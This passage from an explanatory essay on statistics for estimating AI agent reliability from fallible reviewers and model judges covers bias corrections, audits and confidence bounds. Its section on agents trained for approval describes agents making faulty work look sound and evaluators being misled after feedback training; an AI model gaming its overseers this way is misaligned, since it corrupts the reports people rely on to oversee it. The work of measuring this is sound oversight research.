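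Leaving such cases out is convenient but misleading. Discarding ambiguous test results will probably bias the estimates, according to the FDA, which suggests calculating the results twice, counting the ambiguous cases as positive and then as negative. Its advice concerns ambiguous results from the new test, but the same approach works when the reference is ambiguous. Baltay and colleagues did this with the 23 indeterminate knees. The classifier's own accuracy can also be calculated from their figures:

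| Reference | Images | Classifier's accuracy | Odds ratio for AI assistance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repository labels | 50 | 70% | 1.23 |
| Panel, indeterminate images left out | 27 | 78% | 1.16 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as healthy | 50 | 70% | 1.02 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as arthritis | 50 | 60% | 1.11 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI, so a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Only the first odds ratio is statistically significant. The classifier's measured accuracy is highest when the hard images are left out, and it varies by 18 points depending on how the panel's indeterminate grades are treated.

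This choice also affected which kind of mistake the students appeared to make, even though their answers were the same in both calculations. With the indeterminate images left out, every error in which a student followed the classifier was a missed case of arthritis. With those images counted as healthy, 247 of 354 such errors were false alarms.

Suppose a panel examines 1,000 of an agent's outputs and finds 780 sound, 120 faulty and 100 impossible to settle. Leaving out the unsettled cases gives a reliability of 87%. Counting them all as faulty gives 78%, and counting them all as sound gives 88%. A report should state this range and the number of unsettled cases. If another agent's range is 82% to 85%, the panel's verdicts don't show which agent is more reliable, even though the first scores higher when unsettled cases are left out (87% against about 85%).

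Another option is to keep the experts' individual votes, so that an output three of five experts accept counts as 0.6. If support for the 100 unsettled outputs averages 60%, the constructed agent scores 84%. This figure estimates how often a randomly chosen expert would accept the agent's work, which may be what a team wants to know, but it doesn't measure whether the work is sound.

Unsettled cases also affect how the team judges its reviewers, because neither approving nor rejecting one is clearly a mistake. The team can calculate s and α from the settled cases and report separately how often reviewers approved the unsettled ones. If reviewers approved 48 of 120 settled faults, the estimate of α would be 40%. If they also approved 95 of the 100 unsettled cases, and a stricter reading of the rules counted all 100 as faults, the estimate would rise to 65%.

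## Can reviewer error be measured once and then corrected for?

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the reviewers' correct acceptance rate s and false approval rate α. A team could measure both rates once, on cases with trusted verdicts, and use them to correct the approval rate of every agent it deploys afterwards. This works only if the rates stay the same across agents. Even then, an expert's time may be better spent checking the agent's work directly.

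### Error rates depend on the cases

A medical test that detects advanced disease easily may miss it at an early stage, so its sensitivity is higher among hospital patients than among people who come for screening. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. Sensitivity and specificity don't carry over between populations, an observation that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein.

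The reviewers' α also changes with the mix of faults. Suppose they approve 10% of the faults in short code changes and 50% of those in long ones. Then α is 0.30 for an agent whose faults are split evenly between short and long changes. It is 0.46 for a newer agent that takes on bigger jobs and has 90% of its faults in long changes.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* works out what happens when a team applies the old error rates to the new agent. Its "judge" is a language model, but the calculation is short enough to repeat for any reviewer. Let s₀ and α₀ be the rates the team measured, with a discrimination gap of Δ₀ = s₀ − α₀, and let s′ and α′ be the rates that apply to the new agent. The new agent's approval rate is r = s′θ + α′(1 − θ), and the team calculates (r − α₀)/Δ₀. Subtracting θ leaves the bias:

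bias = [θ(s′ − s₀) + (1 − θ)(α′ − α₀)]/Δ₀

Suppose the newer agent is 90% reliable and s is 0.95 for both agents. Reviewers approve 90.1% of its work, which is very close to its true reliability. Correcting with the old α of 0.30 raises this to 92.5%. A change in s causes a larger error because most of the work is sound. If α had stayed at 0.30 and s had fallen to 0.90, the corrected figure would have been 83.1%, almost 7 points too low.

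This derivation doesn't require the reviewer to be a model. The paper assumes that the judge treats identical work identically, whichever agent produced it, but human reviewers often know which agent they are reviewing and may trust one more than another. The formula still holds in that case because s′ and α′ are the rates for that agent, though the team has one more reason to expect them to differ from s₀ and α₀.

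### Four simulated agents

The paper tested the reused correction on four simulated agents whose true success rates were known. The correction used the exact average error rates from the calibration data, so all remaining bias came from applying those rates to different agents. The largest bias was 24.5 percentage points. Intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time contained it 1.6% of the time, and the corrected scores never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

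Estimates based on a random audit had a bias below 0.003, and their intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time. The simulation used some real evaluation data, but its agents were invented to differ in the kinds of work they produced, so the 24.5-point result is possible but not necessarily typical.

One remedy is to measure s and α separately for each kind of work. In the simulation, correcting with these rates was accurate when they were already known, but estimating them took a lot of labelling. The paper divides sessions into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and counts a group as covered if it has at least five successes and five failures with trusted labels. With 600 labels, the covered groups made up only 21% of the new agent's sessions. With 4,800, they made up 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. An audit of a random 12% of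 the agent's sessions had an average error of about 2 points. The paper doesn't report how many sessions that was, so we can't compare how much labelling the two methods need.

### Long sessions

The paper's motivating example is that automatic judges become less accurate on long sessions. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third of a set of web-browsing sessions, but only 18% to 48% of successful runs among the longest, including those that hit a step limit. When error rates measured on all but one of the agents were used to correct the remaining agent's success rate, the result was between 18.6 percentage points too low and 9.7 too high.

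These figures come from an earlier analysis of public data, which the paper did not rerun. The data are from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), in which experts labelled 1,302 sessions by agents built on four language models. A second annotator checked one agent's sessions on one of the five benchmarks and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of them. *AgentRewardBench* reports that GPT-4o, used as a judge, recognised 80% or 83% of the successes across sessions of all lengths, depending on how it was shown the final web page. An average that high suggests that few of the successful runs were long. A team that knew only the average would not expect the judge to do worse on an agent that often succeeds after many steps.

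*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found a similar drop when automatic evaluators had to pick the better of two sessions. Accuracy was fairly stable for sessions under 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), but above 32,000 tokens several evaluators did worse than chance. Neither result proves that length causes the drop, since long sessions also tend to involve harder tasks. Both results also concern models, and people reading a long log may fail in other ways.

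### When the agent improves

Teams most often need to compare a new version of an agent with the one it replaces. Li studied this using 35 sets of code patches that different models produced with the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent. Three language models judged whether each patch resolved its GitHub issue, and the project's tests served as the reference. Before seeing any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions to compare, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

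Without correction, the judges' estimate of the difference between two versions was wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

This follows from the bias formula, whose numerator, δ, is the part of the change in approval rate caused only by changes in the error rates. An uncorrected comparison is off by δ minus the shrinkage, which is (1 − Δ) times the true difference. The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges δ by dividing it by Δ. If the true difference is 2 points, δ is 1 point and Δ is 0.65, the uncorrected comparison is off by 0.3 points and the corrected one by 1.5. Successive versions usually differ little, so there is not much shrinkage to remove.

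Some of the increase to 19.5 points comes from sampling error, which dividing by a small Δ magnifies, rather than from a real change in the judges' accuracy. In about a quarter of Li's resampled data sets, the estimated gap for at least one old version was zero or negative, so the correction could not be calculated.

Li also found that the judges accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents, even among patches for the same issue. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, the rankings by capability and by false acceptance were almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.94. The judges' gap Δ fell as capability rose. Better agents may make subtler mistakes. But the tests can also fail patches that work, and if capable agents write more of those, some of the judges' "false" acceptances were correct. No person has yet reviewed the disputed patches independently.

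The judges saw only the issue and the patch, so persuasive summaries don't explain the pattern. In a separate randomised test, Li added the agent's closing message and found no detectable rise in false acceptance.

A judge can also react to an agent's habits. In Li's customer-service data, one judge penalised an agent for a procedural habit that the benchmark doesn't score, and so preferred the other agent, whose success rate was nine points lower.

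Some teams regularly check their reviewers or judges against a fixed set of old cases. Li points out that this can detect changes in the judge but not new errors caused by a new agent's output, because the set contains none of that output.

### Agents trained on approval

The problem may be worse if developers train an agent to win approval. The agent can raise its approval rate by doing more sound work, making its sound work easier to recognise, or making its faulty work look better. Suppose training leaves a hypothetical agent's reliability at 80% and s at 0.95, but raises α from 0.30 to 0.50. The approval rate rises from 82% to 86%, and a correction that uses the old α gives a reliability of 86%, although it is still 80%.

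There is some evidence that reviewers' error rates change as a model is trained. Wen and colleagues first reported in 2024 that training a model with human feedback can make human evaluators more likely to approve its wrong outputs. Li connects this with a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues on reward models, which are models trained to score outputs in place of people. When developers optimise a model against a fixed reward model, the scores keep rising after the true quality of the outputs has begun to fall.

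Li describes the errors that change between agent versions as the evaluation-time counterpart of these findings. The newer data are consistent with that, but they don't show that training on approval caused the change. As far as the study shows, the agents weren't trained on feedback from Li's judges, and fixing an agent's obvious mistakes for any other reason would also leave subtle ones. Either way, a team needs to remeasure α on the new agent's own faults after each round of training.

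### What the correction costs in precision

Suppose now that the error rates do apply to the agent. The corrected estimate still has sampling error from three sources, because the team has to estimate r, s and α. With N reviewed actions, n₁ calibration cases known to be sound and n₀ known to be faulty, Choi and colleagues give its variance as approximately:

variance = [r(1 − r)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀]/Δ²

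Take the usual constructed reviewers (s = 0.95, α = 0.30) and an agent that is 80% reliable. The log holds 10,000 verdicts, and the team has 100 sound and 100 faulty calibration cases:

| Quantity estimated | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approval rate r, from 10,000 verdicts | 0.000015 | 4% |
| Correct acceptance rate s, from 100 sound cases | 0.000304 | 75% |
| False approval rate α, from 100 faulty cases | 0.000084 | 21% |

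The terms add up to 0.000403. Dividing by Δ² (0.4225) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Increasing the number of verdicts from 10,000 to a million would reduce it only to 3.0 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the calibration cases.

If an expert instead checks 200 randomly chosen agent actions and the team ignores the approvals, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. This direct audit is slightly more precise and doesn't depend on s or α.

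Most of the uncertainty comes from s, so the best split of the calibration cases here is about 131 sound and 69 faulty, which lowers the standard error to just under 3.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample, say ten cases of each kind, to find a good split.

Even this comparison makes the correction look better than it is. Because nobody knows in advance which actions are faulty, an expert has to check about 500 random actions to find 100 faults when 20% of actions are faulty. Those 500 checks alone would estimate the agent's reliability with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Planting faults avoids the search, but planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own.

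### When calibration saves labels

Choi and colleagues tested how often calibrating a judge takes fewer human labels than a direct audit of the same precision. Eight language models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Calibration needed fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairs on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which also includes images. These counts assume unlimited free verdicts from the judge and the best possible split of calibration cases, and they leave out the effort of finding those cases.

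The most favourable pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, where a direct audit would have needed 1.45 times as many labels. After Choi and colleagues added the price of running the judge, calibration saved money in that pair if a human label cost more than about $0.09. The threshold was $21.55 in the least favourable of the six pairs.

Lee and colleagues' formulas give the accuracy reviewers need for calibration to beat a direct audit with the same number of labels. If reviewers are equally accurate on sound and faulty work and the supply of verdicts is unlimited, they must be right at least 85% of the time when half of the agent's work is sound, 89% when 80% is sound, and 96% when 95% is sound. None of the seven model judges that Lee and colleagues tried on people's preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, although one judge was good enough on an easier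 benchmark.

A team can partly avoid choosing between calibrating and auditing, though, because the expert labels from a random audit also show how often the reviewers' verdicts were right.

### Combining approvals with a random audit

Augmented inverse-probability weighting starts with a guess about every action and then uses the audited actions to correct the guesses. Each estimate requires three steps:

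1. For every action, estimate the chance that it is sound from the reviewer's verdict and anything else on record, and average these estimates.
2. For each audited action, subtract the estimate from the expert's verdict (1 for sound, 0 for faulty) and divide by the action's chance of being audited.
3. Add up the results of step 2, divide by the total number of actions, and add this to the average from step 1.

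In the constructed log, reviewers approved 8,200 of 10,000 actions. Suppose the team guesses that 95% of approved actions and 20% of rejected ones are sound, which would make 81.5% of all actions sound. An expert then audits a random 200 actions and finds that 152 of the 164 approved and 8 of the 36 rejected are sound. The team's guesses implied 163 sound actions in the audit, but the expert found 160, so the guesses were 1.5 percentage points too high overall. Subtracting that from 81.5% gives an estimate of 80%.

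Bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If the team had guessed 50% for every action, the audit would have shown that this was 30 points too low, and the estimate would still be 80%. In practice a statistical model makes the guesses, and it must not use an action's own audit result to guess about that action. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* therefore divides the data into parts and makes the guesses for each part from the other parts.

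Basic prediction-powered inference is the special case where the guess is the reviewer's verdict. Reviewers approved 82% of all actions. In the audit, they approved 164 of 200 actions and the expert approved 160, so the team subtracts 2 points from the 82%. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version, which gives less weight to less informative verdicts, is as precise as the augmented method in large samples, and that no standard method can do better with the same data.

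The next table compares the methods for two constructed cases, one with careful reviewers and one with hasty reviewers. Each case has 10,000 verdicts and 200 expert labels. The careful reviewers are the ones from the example above. The hasty reviewers have the α of 0.864 from Anthropic's experiment and an assumed s of 0.98, and 90% of the actions they see are sound.

| Method | Standard error, careful reviewers | Standard error, hasty reviewers |
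|---|---:|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 sound and 100 faulty cases | 3.1 points | 11.4 points |
| Random audit alone | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Augmented weighting or the tuned version | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

Combining the 10,000 approvals with the audit makes the 200 expert labels worth about 360 if the reviewers are careful, but only about 208 if they are hasty. With hasty reviewers, the basic version of this method is slightly worse than ignoring the approvals, because it gives them full weight.

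Chen and colleagues found much the same on real data. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models. For this they used two language models as judges, plus human labels for a random tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful, while those of the tuned and augmented methods were 27 to 30 points wide. But the 40 to 50 human labels alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so these judges, whose gaps were between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have contributed little.

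*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a different approach for teams with very few labels. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but limits the error rates to a range that the labelled cases make plausible. This can introduce a small bias, but it makes the estimates vary less. In the paper's tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all cases alike. A version that also grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

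The audited cases have to come from the agent whose reliability the team wants to know. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the audited cases contain a different share of sound work than the work being evaluated. In the constructed example, if only half of the audited work were sound, reviewers would have overstated its reliability by 12.5 points, and subtracting that from 82% would give 69.5% instead of 80%. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as s and α stay the same, but they may not, as Fiedler found with Gemma and Qwen. A new random audit of each agent avoids both problems.

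### Designing the audit

Auditing the most doubtful cases more heavily helps only slightly. In a simulation in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the best possible allocation of audits reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with choosing cases uniformly at random. A poor allocation can make the estimate less accurate than random sampling would. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 to check. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from every group gave 4.6, because most of the labels went to small groups.

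Approvals help less when comparing two versions of an agent than when measuring one. The two versions succeed and fail on largely the same tasks, so there is less difference to detect from the verdicts. In Li's data, adding the judges' verdicts to an audit of 80 tasks narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%, about as much as auditing nine more tasks would.

Teams also tend to watch an audit and stop when the result looks clear. Ordinary 95% intervals aren't designed for this. When *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recalculated them after each of 3,000 simulated sessions, only 53.5% of runs had intervals that contained the true value every time. The paper's wider intervals, which remain valid however often the team looks, did so in 99.5% of runs. Tasks from the same code project also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than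 the same number of unrelated tasks.

### The auditor must be right

All these methods treat the expert's verdict as the truth, so an audit replaces the reviewers' errors with the auditor's. If an auditor passes 98% of sound work and 20% of faulty work, a direct audit of the constructed agent will approach 82.4% as the sample grows, rather than the true 80%. Augmented weighting and prediction-powered inference will approach the same wrong figure. The intervals will narrow around it, so a larger audit will make the team more confident in a wrong estimate.

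The low bias in the four-agent simulation doesn't contradict this, because the simulated human labels were correct by construction. Choi and colleagues show that a team can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the auditor as well, if it knows the auditor's error rates. Estimating those rates takes another set of cases with verdicts more trustworthy than the auditor's, and the uncertainty from that set carries over into the final estimate. The team eventually has to accept a verdict as correct, and it has better grounds for doing so if the auditor ran the code or checked the database than if the auditor only read the same summary as everyone else.

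### When the audit finds no faults

Suppose an expert audits 200 random actions and finds nothing wrong. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero, which can't be right. A better approach is to ask how high the fault rate f could be without making this result surprising. The chance of finding no faults in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 5% gives an upper limit of approximately:

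f = 3/n

If the team audits 200 of the agent's actions and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the agent's actions are faulty. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a week, that still allows for almost 150 faulty ones. Ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 audited actions with no faults, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, an audit of 200 actions will find no faults about 82% of the time.

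The limit also holds only if the auditor would have recognised any fault. If the auditor catches only half of faults, the limit doubles to about 3%. To check for rare but serious failures, a team can concentrate its audits on the actions that could cause them. If 5% of an agent's actions can delete data, 200 clean audits of those actions show that harmful deletions make up less than about 0.075% of all its actions. These audits provide no information about other kinds of fault.

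*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure the team has never seen. This is like estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to an undiscovered species. The limit remains valid even if the team checks it after every session and stops testing when it is low enough.

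In a test on about 5,000 real coding sessions containing 538 kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to conclude that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. Using a cheap automatic labeller and auditing only some of its labels reduced the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The "trusted" labels came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment measured how much labelling the method can save but did not test whether the labels were right.
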